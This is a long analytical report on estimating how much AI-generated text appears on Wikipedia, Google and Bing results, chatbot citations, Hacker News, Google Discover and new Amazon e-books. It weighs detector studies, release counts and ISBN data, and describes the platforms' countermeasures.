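Brooks and colleagues tested 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. They set two AI-text detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, so that each would flag no more than about 1% of articles from before March 2022. GPTZero then flagged 156 of the new articles (5.4%), and Binoculars flagged 96 (3.3%). Subtracting the 1% from GPTZero's figure gives the paper's estimate of 4.4%. This is a lower bound because the researchers didn't correct for AI articles the detectors missed, and because they used GPTZero's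 probability that AI wrote the entire text, which would tend to leave out lightly edited articles.

The two detectors agreed in flagging 45 of the new articles. If their flags had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about five. Among the older articles, where nearly all flags are mistakes, they agreed on none. This is good evidence that AI text had increased.

The researchers read the edit histories of those 45 articles. Eight promoted a business or something similar, including an estate that was for sale, and eight pushed a view on a political subject. Others seemed to come from knowledgeable hobbyists using a chatbot to write about snakes or fungi, and three were declared translations. The articles that either detector flagged had 0.67 footnotes per sentence, compared with 0.97 for new articles in general.

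Some smaller Wikipedias have far more automatic text, but most of it isn't what people mean by AI. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automatic generation methods, reports that over half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions are automatically generated. Volunteers have long used simple programs to turn databases into short articles, as the first Wikipedia bot did with US census results.

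### What Wikipedia has done about it

English Wikipedia's volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023. One founder told 404 Media for *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that members had noticed unnatural writing and compiled a list of telltale phrases by reproducing the style with ChatGPT. They have since moved from looking for these phrases to checking sources. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, describes an article about a beetle in which AI-written passages cited real but irrelevant German and French publications, including a French one about a different species.

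Administrators on English Wikipedia can now delete an article quickly if it shows clear signs of being machine-written, but a high detector score alone isn't enough. The site has also banned AI-generated articles, as IBTimes UK reported in *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). The Ukrainian edition adopted a similar rule in May 2026, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Its editors can't use a language model to write or rewrite an article, but they can use one to proofread their own text, or to translate an article if they know both languages and check the result carefully.

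It is not known whether these rules have reduced the share of AI articles. The August 2024 estimate came before the bans, so finding out would require running the same test on a recent month's new articles. Even then, a lower figure could mean that editors had stopped using AI, that administrators were deleting AI articles sooner, or that detectors were missing text from newer models.

Wiki Education, which helps university teachers set Wikipedia editing as coursework, checks students' contributions with Pangram. When it ran the detector on years of past student work, none of the work written before late 2022 was flagged, according to its *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). One teacher said he could always find a way that a flagged passage broke Wikipedia's rule that readers must be able to verify claims, but this is one person's experience, and he was looking for faults. Some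 flags came from AI text that was already in the articles before the students edited them.

Wikipedia articles also cite AI-generated text. The French technology publication Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that rely heavily on AI. Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). Brooks and colleagues' method can't detect this problem, because an article that cites those sites may be written entirely by a person.

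## Measuring what readers are shown: front pages, search results and feeds

Readers see only a small part of what people publish, selected by editors, search engines, feeds or users' votes. Because of this selection, the share of AI-generated text in what they see can be very different from the share in everything published.

Let *p* be the AI share of the items people submit, *a* the chance that an AI item is selected, and *h* the chance that a human one is. Then

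AI share shown = *p*·*a* / (*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*h*).

Suppose people submit 1,000 articles to a website, and AI wrote half of them. If the editors accept 2% of the AI articles and 10% of the human ones, they publish 10 AI articles and 50 human ones, so the AI share falls from 50% to 17%. Only the ratio of the two acceptance rates matters, so rates of 0.2% and 1% would also give 17%. If the rates are equal, the AI share stays at 50%. If the editors accept no AI articles, readers see none.

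### Clarkesworld

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* comes close to that last case. In *A Concerning Trend* (2023), its editor, Neil Clarke, wrote that he had noticed more spam among the submissions since early in the pandemic. In the first two weeks of February 2023, after ChatGPT arrived, 38% of submissions led to bans, according to Gizmodo. Good e-Reader gives 700 human stories and 500 machine-written ones for that month, which makes *p* about 42%. Clarke stopped taking submissions because his team could no longer find the stories they wanted among the rest.

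The magazine reopened in March 2023. According to Clarke's *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026) and earlier posts on his blog, an automated check now moves suspicious stories into a separate queue, which he reads himself. He bans an author only when he is certain, and he has published some stories that the check had wrongly set aside. He has banned thousands of people, and says the new system has handled surges much worse than the one that closed the magazine.

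In 2025 the magazine received 14,805 submissions, not counting those that led to bans. That was about 130 a month more than in 2024. The number of stories Clarke suspected of AI assistance or translation grew by about the same amount, so these stories account for roughly all of the growth. None of the suspected stories had a chance of reaching the second round of reading.

Clarke says that *Clarkesworld* has never published an AI-generated story. A story good enough to fool him wouldn't appear in his counts, but readers have clearly seen almost none of the AI-generated stories submitted. Keeping them out has taken up his own time, and he has had to put off plans to accept submissions in other languages. In spring 2025, people who searched Google for the magazine could nevertheless read a claim, written by Google's own AI, that it published AI-generated stories.

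### Google's search results

A magazine that receives about 15,000 stories a year can have a person look at each one. A search engine can't have people check every page, so it is harder to predict which pages it will show.

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results collected for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. The firm kept the English-language articles and lists and ran them through Surfer's AI detector, 500 words at a time. An article counted as AI-written if the detector attributed more than half its text to AI. By this rule, 86% of the articles counted as human-written and 14% as AI-written.

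Rearranging the formula shows how strongly Google would have to favour human articles to produce that result. If *s* is the AI share shown, then

*h* / *a* = (1 − *s*) / *s* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

With *s* at 14% and *p* at 50% (Graphite's figure for new articles), this comes to 86 / 14, so a human article would be about six times as likely to appear as an AI one.

That is a rough estimate, mainly because search results include old pages. If half of the ranking articles were older than ChatGPT, AI would have written 28% of the newer ones, and the ratio would drop to 2.6. If only 28% of the ranking articles were newer, AI would have written half of those, and Google wouldn't have favoured human articles at all. Graphite didn't report how old the articles were.

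Detector errors have the opposite effect. In Graphite's tests, Surfer's detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles as AI-generated and missed 0.6% of AI ones. Applying the correction formula lowers the 14% to about 10% and raises the ratio to nearly 9.

Graphite also found that AI articles ranked lower when they did appear, making up only 7% of first-place results. When a human article and an AI article appeared for the same search term, the human one tended to rank higher, by more than chance would explain. Google could produce this pattern without recognising AI writing, because AI text is less common on well-linked sites, and a search engine that rewards links would rank those sites higher.

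The search software company Ahrefs repeated the exercise for Google in June 2026, using its own detector on about 150,000 pages from the top ten results of 100,000 searches. Pages that were at least 80% AI text made up 8.4% of first-place results and 11.7% of tenth-place results, according to Search Engine Journal. Pages that were at least half AI text made up 17.8% of the top three results. Human writing still does better near the top, but its advantage looks smaller than in Graphite's study.

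Ahrefs' *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content* also compares how often pages appear in people's search results. Pages with less AI text appeared two to three times as often as those with a lot. This is a more direct estimate of *h* / *a* than the six-to-one figure because it doesn't require a guess at *p*. Older and better-known pages may still account for some of the advantage. Little of it comes from Google leaving AI pages out of its index, which contained 49% of the pages with the least AI text and 40% of those with the most.

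**An independent test on Bing.** In *DeGenTWeb*, He, Ardi and colleagues (2026) searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 random articles from the how-to site wikiHow between February and August 2025, and looked at the top 20 results for each. Unlike Graphite and Ahrefs, they do not make money from companies that want search traffic. They judged each site as a whole, using Binoculars scores from 15 of its pages. Of the 18,169 sites with enough suitable text, 13.6% consisted mostly of AI text. Those sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 against 11.

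For 43.8% of the searches, at least one of the top ten results led to an AI site. The AI share of all results was far lower. The 2,470 AI sites appeared about 6.1 times each, or some 15,000 times in 200,000 results, which is 7.5%. The share rises to about 14% if the sites that the researchers couldn't classify are left out.

Whether Bing favours human sites depends on which sites its results are compared with. In the researchers' sample from Common Crawl, 7.3% of all sites were mostly AI, but 25.0% of those first archived in early 2025 were. AI sites were about twice as likely as human ones to appear in Bing's results if the first figure is the baseline, but about half as likely if the second is. The six-to-one estimate for Google has the same weakness, since nobody knows exactly which pages were competing for places in its results.

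An old web address may help an AI site rank. About two-thirds of the AI sites in Bing's results used addresses that the Internet Archive had saved before 2023, and some had since changed hands or purpose. CGS.org, for example, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later carried generic blog posts on topics from weather to tattoos.

He, Ardi and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. When they tested their method on 67 sites built with the September 2026 version of Wix's AI site builder, it missed all of them.

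### The sources that chatbots cite

Chatbots also select pages when they search the web. Graphite turned 1,000 of its search terms into questions for ChatGPT and Perplexity, and Surfer's AI detector flagged 18% of the articles each chatbot cited. Correcting for the detector's errors lowers the estimate to about 14%.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots. They ran 19,154 of the pages the chatbots cited through Pangram, which classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because its denominator includes pages whose text the researchers couldn't retrieve. If they retrieved the usual 73% of pages, it should be about 10%.

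These results are lower than Graphite's for the same two chatbots, perhaps because Graphite counted only articles and lists. Allaham and Diakopoulos included government pages and Wikipedia, which chatbots cite often. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations but supplied 2.9% of the AI-written sources. Pangram may also have missed some AI text. It classed 31% of 105 articles from known AI news sites as human-written, although people may have written some of them.

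A chatbot's choice of sources can also favour AI text. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites Kakimov and colleagues' study of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. On questions about subjects such as health and money, the summaries cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers adjusted for each document's search ranking. If this holds more widely, *a* is larger than *h* at this step, and people who read only the summary get more AI-derived information than those who scroll down to the links.

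The possible harm is harder to measure. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reported on simulations by Graphite in which models that relied on AI-written sources increasingly gave the same recommendations. Simulations can't show how often this happens to people using real chatbots.

### Hacker News

Programmers submit links to Hacker News and vote on which ones reach the front page. Its users often complain about AI-written articles, but there is very little measurement of how common they are.

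The most relevant test is in *How much of HN is AI?*, by the blogger lcamtuf, who ran the top five Hacker News stories for each day of February 2026 through Pangram and read the ones it flagged. One of them, an essay arguing that AI is an exoskeleton and not a coworker, had reached third place on 19 February. The blogger thought the flags were right and that Pangram had missed a couple more. The post charts the results without stating a percentage. The sample was only 140 stories, so a share of 10% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and one month is too short to show a trend.

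Other counts with similar titles don't measure AI-generated text. *How much of Hacker News is AI?*, from August 2026, counts posts *about* AI, which made up 15% or 19% of one day's posts, depending on the filter. Commenters pointed out that people can write about AI without using it. Krebs, in *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns*, looked for signs of AI in the design, not the wording, of about 1,400 pages from the section where users present their own projects.

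There seems to be no year-by-year series measuring AI text on the Hacker News front page. A researcher could easily make one by taking the front-page links from the same month of every year since 2019 and running the linked pages through one detector at one threshold. Until somebody does, claims that AI text has taken over Hacker News rest on its users' impressions.

### Google Discover and Google News

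Discover is the feed of articles that Google shows people on their phones without their searching for anything. Two-thirds of the traffic that leading British and American publishers got from Google came through Discover, according to *Google now prioritising Youtube and X over publishers on Discover* (Ponsford, 2026).

The best evidence comes from France and rests on a list of AI news sites that the journalist Jean-Marc Manach compiles for Next. The list had passed 4,000 sites by mid-2025 and reached 8,900 by December 2025 and nearly 15,000 by July 2026. Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites*, published in mid-2025, describes how the sites' owners, mostly search marketing experts, try to get them into Google Discover to earn advertising money.

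*Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) reports that 251 of the 8,900 AI sites on the list had at some point been among the 1,000 sites that Discover recommended most. About 97% had never been in the top 1,000. AI sites did not necessarily fill a quarter of the top 1,000 at any one time, because the ranking changes and a site was counted even if it appeared only once.

The audience company Médiamétrie then measured visits to these sites with a panel of about 20,000 people. In October 2025 the sites had 15.7 million visitors, and GESTE's *Un quart des Français consultent des sites générés par l'IA* (2025) led with the finding that a quarter of French people visit them. (GESTE is an association of French online publishers, which compete with these sites.) But the monthly count includes anyone who opened a single AI article by accident. On an average day the AI sites had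 4.4 million page views and news sites had 170.8 million, so the AI sites' share was about 2.5%. Visitors spent 1 minute 15 seconds a day on the AI sites, compared with 11 minutes 14 seconds on news sites. Multiplying these times by the number of visitors gives the AI sites about 1.1% of the total time.

These figures cover only the AI sites that had done well in Discover, so the total for all AI news sites must be somewhat higher.

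By April 2026 the monthly audience had reached 23 million, according to GESTE's *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026). This total isn't quite comparable with the earlier one because it covered 232 sites, including sites recommended by Microsoft's news portal MSN, while the earlier one covered the 186 listed sites that panel members had visited. Between January and October 2025, when the list stayed the same, the audience grew only from 14.7 million to 15.7 million.

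Outside France there are striking cases but no estimates of how common they are. Waugh (2025), in *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform*, reported that people had viewed invented stories from brand-new sites tens of millions of times in one week. 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* gives several examples from Google News, a separate service, of sites that used AI to copy other outlets' reporting. Neither investigation counted the ordinary articles Google showed alongside these, so we can't tell from them whether readers met such stories often or rarely.

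Google now generates much of the AI text in Discover. Marfeel's *Google Discover’s Shift to AI, Youtube and X* reports that AI summaries of publishers' articles make up 51% of the feed in the United States, Brazil and Mexico. Marfeel sells analytics to publishers, and its figure needs independent confirmation. If it is roughly right, about half of a Discover feed in those countries could be AI text even if people wrote all the summarized articles.

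### What Google and Hacker News have done

Google told 404 Media that it doesn't focus on whether a person or an AI wrote a news article, but it does act against some low-quality AI text. In its 2025 guidelines, it tells the people who grade its search results to give the lowest rating to a page whose main content is almost all AI-generated, with little original material added. Google (2026) announced that it changed Discover in February 2026 to show more local and original articles and less clickbait.

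The figures show no clear effect from Google's measures. The detection company Originality.ai, which keeps a running count of AI text in Google's top results, put the share at 11.3% in May 2024, according to htxt's *AI content is starting to flood the top Google search results* (2024). By September 2025 it was 17.3%, according to the Hindi edition of the count, *Google खोज परिणामों में AI सामग्री की मात्रा*. People were also publishing more AI text by then, so the share might have risen further without those measures.

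In France, the AI sites had more visitors two months after the Discover change than in the previous October, but the share of their traffic that came from Google fell from 77% to a little over 60%. The Discover change could have caused the drop, if it had reached France by then, or the drop could reflect the addition of sites that MSN recommends.

Hacker News has avoided labelling articles as AI-generated. In a July 2026 discussion, *Add flag for AI-generated articles*, someone who appears to be its moderator replied that users who flag a post would probably have to give a reason in future, with AI authorship as one of the choices. The site has already limited new accounts' access to the section for users' own projects, after AI coding tools brought a surge of submissions. Krebs reports that the number of posts there dipped in March 2026, just as the limit came in. The AI share of the remaining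 posts is unknown.

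## Counting AI-generated books on Amazon

Nobody outside Amazon has a complete list of the books it sells, so researchers have to use its website to work out how many books people publish. Reimers and Waldfogel used the advanced search page, where anyone can search for English-language e-books by category and month of publication. They searched all 30 categories for every month from January 2020 to December 2025.

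### How many e-books people publish

Amazon's results page begins with a line such as "1-16 of 843 results". The total is exact below 1,000, rounded to the nearest thousand between 1,000 and 10,000, and rounded to the nearest ten thousand above that. This rounding is too coarse for tracking monthly growth, so the researchers used the number of results pages, which Amazon reports up to a maximum of 400. Each page lists 16 books, so the page count gives totals of up to 6,400 to within 16 books. Seven categories, including romance, self-help and children's books, became too large for either method, so the researchers added up the totals for their 148 subcategories.

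By this count, people published about 100,000 new e-books a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. The rise began slightly before ChatGPT. The monthly figure was already about 120,000 by late 2022, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by the research institute that published the paper. Most of the increase came in 2025, so that year's total was only 2.4 times the total for 2022, although by the end of the year the monthly figure was triple its mid-2022 level.

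The search finds only books that Amazon still lists. Older books have had more time to disappear, which would make the growth look larger than it was. If Amazon has removed a lot of recent AI books, the growth was larger than it looks. If a book listed in several categories is counted once in each, the totals are too high. This would affect the growth only if authors have changed how many categories they choose. None of these errors seems likely to produce a tripling.

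### How many of them contain AI text

To estimate the AI share, Reimers and Waldfogel drew random books from the search results and ran the previews of 48,193 of them through Pangram's detector. They counted a book as AI if the detector found any AI text in its preview.

The detected share was close to zero from 2020 to 2022. This part of the sample contains 9,923 books, so the result also suggests that there are very few false positives. The share then climbed, reaching 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025. The yearly averages, shown in the table, are lower.

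| Year | New e-books | Detected AI share | New e-books without detected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | near zero | about 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23.1% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 33.6% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 52.7% | 1.45 million |

So "more than half of new e-books" is right for 2025 as a whole, but "more than 60%" is right for only part of the year. Both figures cover only new releases. The three years' totals add up to about 2.6 million AI books, or 26% of the 10.2 million e-books released since the start of 2020. AI books must make up a smaller share of the whole Kindle store, because it also contains the books people published before 2020.

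### An estimate that needs no detector

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated the AI share from the release counts alone. If people had gone on publishing as many books as in 2022, and AI accounts for all the growth since then, then

AI share = (releases now − releases in 2022) / releases now.

With round numbers for late 2025, this gives

(300,000 − 100,000) / 300,000 = 67%.

The actual monthly average for 2022 was about 107,000, which lowers the result to 64%. Applied to the yearly totals, the formula gives 27% for 2023, 30% for 2024 and 58% for 2025, compared with detected shares of 23%, 34% and 53%. (The researchers left May 2024 out of their chart because the search returned oddly large numbers for it. If the 2024 total leaves it out too, the estimate for that year rises to 36%.)

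The agreement is reassuring because the two methods have so little in common. A detector that flagged far too many books, or missed most of the AI-generated ones, would be unlikely to match the growth in releases three years in a row.

But the formula overstates AI's share if people published more books for reasons unrelated to AI. If human output had grown by 10% a year, it would have reached about 133,000 books a month by 2025, and AI's share of the 300,000 monthly releases would be 56%. The formula understates the share if authors who would have published anyway switch to AI, because their books add AI text without adding to the total. If every author switched and releases stayed at 100,000 a month, the formula would give 0% when the true share was 100%.

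Applying the formula to single categories shows both errors. The table compares each category's busiest month in 2025 with its busiest month in 2022. The last column ranks categories by detected AI share for 2023 to 2025, because Reimers and Waldfogel chart these shares without printing the percentages.

| Category | Growth in releases | AI share implied by growth | Rank by detected AI share (of 30) |
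|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 9.1 times | 89% | 1st |
| Sports and outdoors | 6.9 times | 86% | 5th |
| Self-help | 5.3 times | 81% | 7th |
| Computers and technology | 4.5 times | 78% | 2nd |
| Romance | 3.1 times | 68% | 27th |
| Religion and spirituality | 2.3 times | 57% | 20th |
| Business and money | 1.6 times | 38% | 3rd |
| Health, fitness and dieting | 1.6 times | 38% | 6th |
| Parenting and relationships | 1.0 times | 0% | 9th |
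| Education and teaching | 0.9 times | below zero | 12th |

The number of parenting books didn't grow, yet the category has one of the higher AI shares. AI books there must have replaced human ones, either because the same authors switched to AI or because some stopped publishing and others started. Romance, by contrast, had the eighth-fastest growth but the fourth-lowest AI share, so either people wrote many more romances themselves or the detector missed AI text that began after the preview. The close match for Amazon as a whole therefore depends partly on errors in different categories cancelling out.

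The detected shares are lowest for comics and children's books, but they are less informative there. Many of these books are mostly pictures, and a text detector can't identify AI-generated images.

Reimers and Waldfogel also collected every book in eight small subcategories, such as economics, US travel and books about women sleuths, and tested books by a selection of authors for AI text. More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by authors who had published before. The growth is therefore plausibly connected with newcomers using AI, but AI can't have written all of the additional books, at least in these subcategories, because more than half of the newcomers' books had no detected AI text.

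### Herbal remedies, success and religion

The highest figures for Amazon come from Originality.ai, which sells one of the detectors tested by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI. The journalist Michael Fraiman wrote up its studies of particular kinds of book.

Fraiman's *82% of Amazon “Herbal Remedies” Books in 2025 Were Likely AI-Written* (2025) covered 558 paperbacks published between January and September 2025. Fraiman's *77% of all “Success” Self-Help Books on Amazon are Likely AI* (2026) covered 844 published between 31 August and 28 November 2025, and *63% of All Religious Books on Amazon are Likely AI-Written* (2026) covered 2,034, most of them from the first half of 2026. Each headline percentage comes from running the detector on the sample pages that Amazon shows to shoppers. The studies also tested sales descriptions and author biographies. Counting these too, the herbal study reported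 that 96% of the books had some AI text on their Amazon page.

| Books | Flagged by Originality.ai | Nearest Amazon category | AI share implied by that category's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal remedies | 82% | Health, fitness and dieting | 38% |
| Success | 77% | Self-help | 81% |
| Religion (14 subcategories) | 63% | Religion and spirituality | 57% |

Reimers and Waldfogel's detected share across all categories from 2023 to 2025 comes to about 40%. The share was higher in health and self-help than in most other categories, and lower in religion than in most. So all three of Originality.ai's figures are well above what one might expect from the academic study, but much of the gap has ordinary explanations.

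The 40% is an average over three years in which the share rose quickly. By late 2025, when the success books came out, AI's share of all new e-books had passed 60%. Most of the religion books came out even later. Publication date alone might explain the whole gap for religion books and more than half of the gap for success books. It explains less of the gap for herbal remedies, since the average for 2025 was 53%.

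**Choice of subcategory.** Herbal remedies are a small part of the health, fitness and dieting category. Fraiman writes that the company chose them deliberately because people ingest what these books recommend, which is a good reason to investigate them but doesn't make them typical of health books. The religion study shows how much subcategories can differ. The detector flagged 78% of books on witchcraft, 51% to 63% of those on Christianity (apart from Mormonism), Islam and Judaism, and 22% of those on Satanism. The study included only 15 books on Sikhism and fewer than 50 on Satanism, so chance could easily shift the 22% figure by ten points.

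**Format.** Originality.ai tested only books available in paperback, while Reimers and Waldfogel tested e-books. Traditional publishers often release a hardback before the paperback, so a search for new paperbacks misses some of the books most likely to have human authors. This would raise the AI share in Originality.ai's sample, though nobody has measured by how much.

**Ratings.** All three studies required an average of at least four stars, which a book can't have until somebody reviews it. About half of the e-books in Reimers and Waldfogel's random sample had no ratings, and AI books attract fewer than human ones. The filter might remove a larger share of AI books than of human ones, which would lower the figure. But a high average doesn't guarantee that a human wrote the book. *The Natural Healing Handbook*, the bestselling herbal-remedies book for most of the summer of 2025, averaged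 4.7 stars from 518 reviews. Fraiman found no trace of its author, of the organization she said she had founded, or of any of the experts who had supposedly praised it.

The rule for counting a book as AI can't explain why Originality.ai's figures are higher than Reimers and Waldfogel's. Originality.ai flags a sample if the detector's score is 50 or more out of 100, whereas Reimers and Waldfogel count a book if it contains any AI text, which is if anything a looser rule.

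False positives don't explain it either. Originality.ai hasn't reported a false-positive rate for any of these three kinds of book, but its study of books about the death of a pet allows a rough estimate. Fraiman's *32% of Books on Pet Loss Available on Amazon are Likely AI* (2026) covered 882 books published since 2010. The detector flagged 261 of the 486 published from 2023 to 2025. If it flagged 32% of the full set, it also flagged about 20 of the 396 earlier books, nearly all of which were published before ChatGPT's release. That is a false-positive rate of about 5%, close to the 4% that Epoch AI measured for the same company's detector. Correcting for false positives at that rate, and assuming the detector missed no AI books, would lower the other three percentages by only one or two points.

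The pet-loss study also shows why the headline about "all religious books on Amazon" is wrong. It found a share of 32% among all qualifying books on sale, old and new, but 67% (147 of 220) among those published in 2025. The 63% for religion covers only new books, and the share of all religious books on Amazon must be far lower, since people have been writing them for a very long time.

Some of the newly released success books that the study counted as human-written were reprints of old works whose copyright has expired, including a new layout of *The Science of Getting Rich*, from 1910. People therefore wrote a somewhat smaller share of the newly written success books than the study's figures suggest.

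Most new paperbacks in these subcategories probably contain AI text, but the exact percentages are less certain, especially for herbal remedies. Fraiman says at least four times as many herbal titles came out in those months as the study tested, so the 82% figure applies to at most a quarter of them.

### A list of 517 children's books

In about a week, a reporter for Indicator found 517 nonfiction children's books, many of them biographies, that seemed to be at least partly AI-generated. The signs were glaring mistakes on the covers, prolific authors with artificial-looking portraits, and reviews that were either fake or very angry.

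The list doesn't give the AI-generated share of books, because it has no total to compare against. Bowker, the company that issues book identification numbers in the United States, recorded 401,716 self-published nonfiction books for children in 2025. The 517 listed books would be about 0.13% of those, though the true AI share is certainly higher. The list does show that such books were easy to find and that Amazon hadn't removed them before a reporter asked.

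### Why official counts tell a different story

If AI has tripled the number of new books, one would expect official records to show it. For several years they hardly did.

Reimers and Waldfogel report that the number of works Americans registered in the copyright class that includes books barely changed, from about 152,000 in 2020 to 156,000 in 2024, with swings in between. But registration is voluntary, and the total is less than a tenth of the number of new e-books on Amazon. People who publish AI books in bulk also have little to gain from registering, because the US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a person has contributed enough of the expression.

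The other official measure is the International Standard Book Number, or ISBN, which identifies an edition of a book. The two academic papers seem to contradict each other on this measure. Reimers and Waldfogel report that the number of new books in Bowker's database fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, and conclude that the AI boom is largely confined to Amazon. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite Bowker figures showing that self-published titles rose 38.7% in 2025, to more than 3.5 million.

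Bowker's own figures, which Publishers Weekly (2026) printed, settle most of this.

| Year | New e-books on Amazon | Self-published ISBNs | Traditionally published ISBNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,287,514 | 2,459,367 | 584,283 |
| 2023 | 1,758,187 (+37%) | 2,637,565 (+7.2%) | 563,019 (−3.6%) |
| 2024 | 1,841,872 (+5%) | 2,545,885 (−3.5%) | 602,428 (+7.0%) |
| 2025 | 3,075,328 (+67%) | 3,529,980 (+38.7%) | 642,242 (+6.6%) |

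Chakrabarty and colleagues' numbers match the table. Reimers and Waldfogel's match neither the self-published column nor the sum of the two ISBN columns, which is 3.20 million for 2023 and 3.15 million for 2024. A later revision by Bowker probably doesn't explain the mismatch, because Publishers Weekly reported the same 2023 totals when they first came out. Perhaps the researchers searched the database with different filters. The number fell in 2024 in both sources, and the papers' findings differ mainly because one stops there and the other continues to 2025.

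With 2025 included, the official count no longer looks so different from Amazon's. Both changed little in 2024 and then jumped in 2025, when self-published ISBNs rose by about 980,000 and new Amazon e-books by about 1.2 million. It was reasonable to conclude from the data up to 2024 that the boom was confined to Amazon, but that conclusion now looks out of date.

The two counts were unlikely to match exactly. Amazon doesn't require an ISBN, as Dan Holloway of the Alliance of Independent Authors points out, so many Kindle books never reach Bowker's records. Bowker also counts some books more than once, because a book published in hardback, paperback and audio uses three ISBNs, as BookBrowse explains.

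ISBN totals also move sharply for reasons unrelated to AI. Bowker's count of books from reprint houses and self-publishing firms rose by 55% in 2012 and fell by 46% in 2013, according to ProQuest (2014). Publishers Weekly (2023) reported that self-published ISBNs rose sharply in 2019, which Bowker attributed to a large order from one self-publishing platform, and fell by 15% in 2021. A jump of 38.7% therefore does not by itself prove that AI was the cause. Bowker attributed the 2025 rise to authors having better tools for writing, publishing and marketing, and being able to release a book in several formats more easily.

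The subjects of the additional books are more informative. Bowker said six genres accounted for over half of the increase: adult fiction, children's fiction, children's nonfiction, games and activities, travel and self-help. Travel and self-help are also among the three fastest-growing categories on Amazon, and both have high AI shares. But a games and activities book, such as one of puzzles or colouring pages, may contain hardly any text for a language model to write.

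### What Amazon has done

Since September 2023, KDP authors have had to tell Amazon about AI-generated content in their books. Amazon could use these disclosures to produce a better estimate than any outsider, but it doesn't show them to shoppers. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied 14,419 novels and found none labeled to show whether it contained AI text. The Authors Guild wants the law to require such labels.

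The disclosure rule hasn't changed, although the newsletter *IndieAuthor Weekly* reported in November 2026 that Amazon had tightened its AI rules during the year. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) checked that claim against 94 archived copies of the guidelines and the current page, and found the same wording in every copy since 20 September 2023. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

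Amazon has more than once changed how many books a person may upload. In September 2023 it set a limit of three new titles a day, "in order to help protect against abuse", according to Publishers Weekly. It expected the limit to affect very few publishers and let them ask for an exception. In a notice that the Authors Guild (2023) quoted, the company also said it hadn't seen a spike in publishing. Reimers and Waldfogel counted 37% more e-books published in 2023 than in 2022, but the increase was gradual, so "spike" may be the wrong word for it.

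Amazon's limit on KDP uploads fell to ten titles a week in 2025. *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the limit has been two a week in each format since 21 September 2026, so an author can still release the same two books as e-books, paperbacks and hardbacks. Amazon said only that it wanted a positive experience for all authors. Holloway thinks the real reason has always been the number of AI books.

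The first limit, three books a day, was far too high to hold down the total. At that rate, about 3,300 accounts could have published all 300,000 of the e-books that appeared each month in late 2025. At the new limit of two a week, it would take about 35,000. The new limit will also slow the most prolific publishers. Noah Felix Bennett, an author in Originality.ai's success study, published 74 books between May and October 2025. The new limit would have allowed him about 52. Coral Hart's 370 novels in under two years average nearly four a week, about twice what one account can now release.

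But most AI books may not come from people like them. The 844 success books were published under 773 author names, and only 29 of those names appeared on more than one book in the three months. Only Amazon can tell how many people are behind the names. A weekly limit of two books would have made almost no difference if each name is a different person, but it could make a large one if a few people are behind many of the names and Amazon can stop them from opening more accounts.

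Amazon also removes books, but the known cases mostly followed questions from reporters. The "summary" of Marie Arana's *LatinoLand* was published under the name Clara Bailey, as were a number of others. Bailey's books disappeared from the site after NPR asked Amazon about her, though Amazon didn't answer. Most of the 517 children's books that Indicator reported were still on sale when the article came out. Amazon may have judged that these were allowed, since its rules don't forbid AI text.

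Rakuten Kobo, a rival e-book seller, screens books before they go on sale. Its chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, has said that it rejected 45% of the titles people tried to upload, partly to give its staff more time for human authors.

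## Judging whether AI books take sales from other books

More books don't necessarily mean less money for each author, because readers might ignore the new ones or buy them on top of what they already buy. Two teams have looked for the effect on Amazon. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI books have reduced what human-written novels earn, but Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that they have made readers slightly better off and haven't displaced established authors.

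### Sales of 14,419 self-published novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied self-published romances, thrillers, fantasy and other genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five biggest publishers gave them daily Amazon sales figures up to 29 June 2026. To compare books of different ages, they mostly used a "launch window", which covers advance orders and the first 90 days on sale.

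| AI text detected | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Revenue per book, 2023 launches | Revenue per book, 2025 launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | $23,877 | $19,739 |
| Light (up to 25%) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | $16,911 | $19,218 |
| Substantial (over 25%) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | $5,776 | $11,576 |

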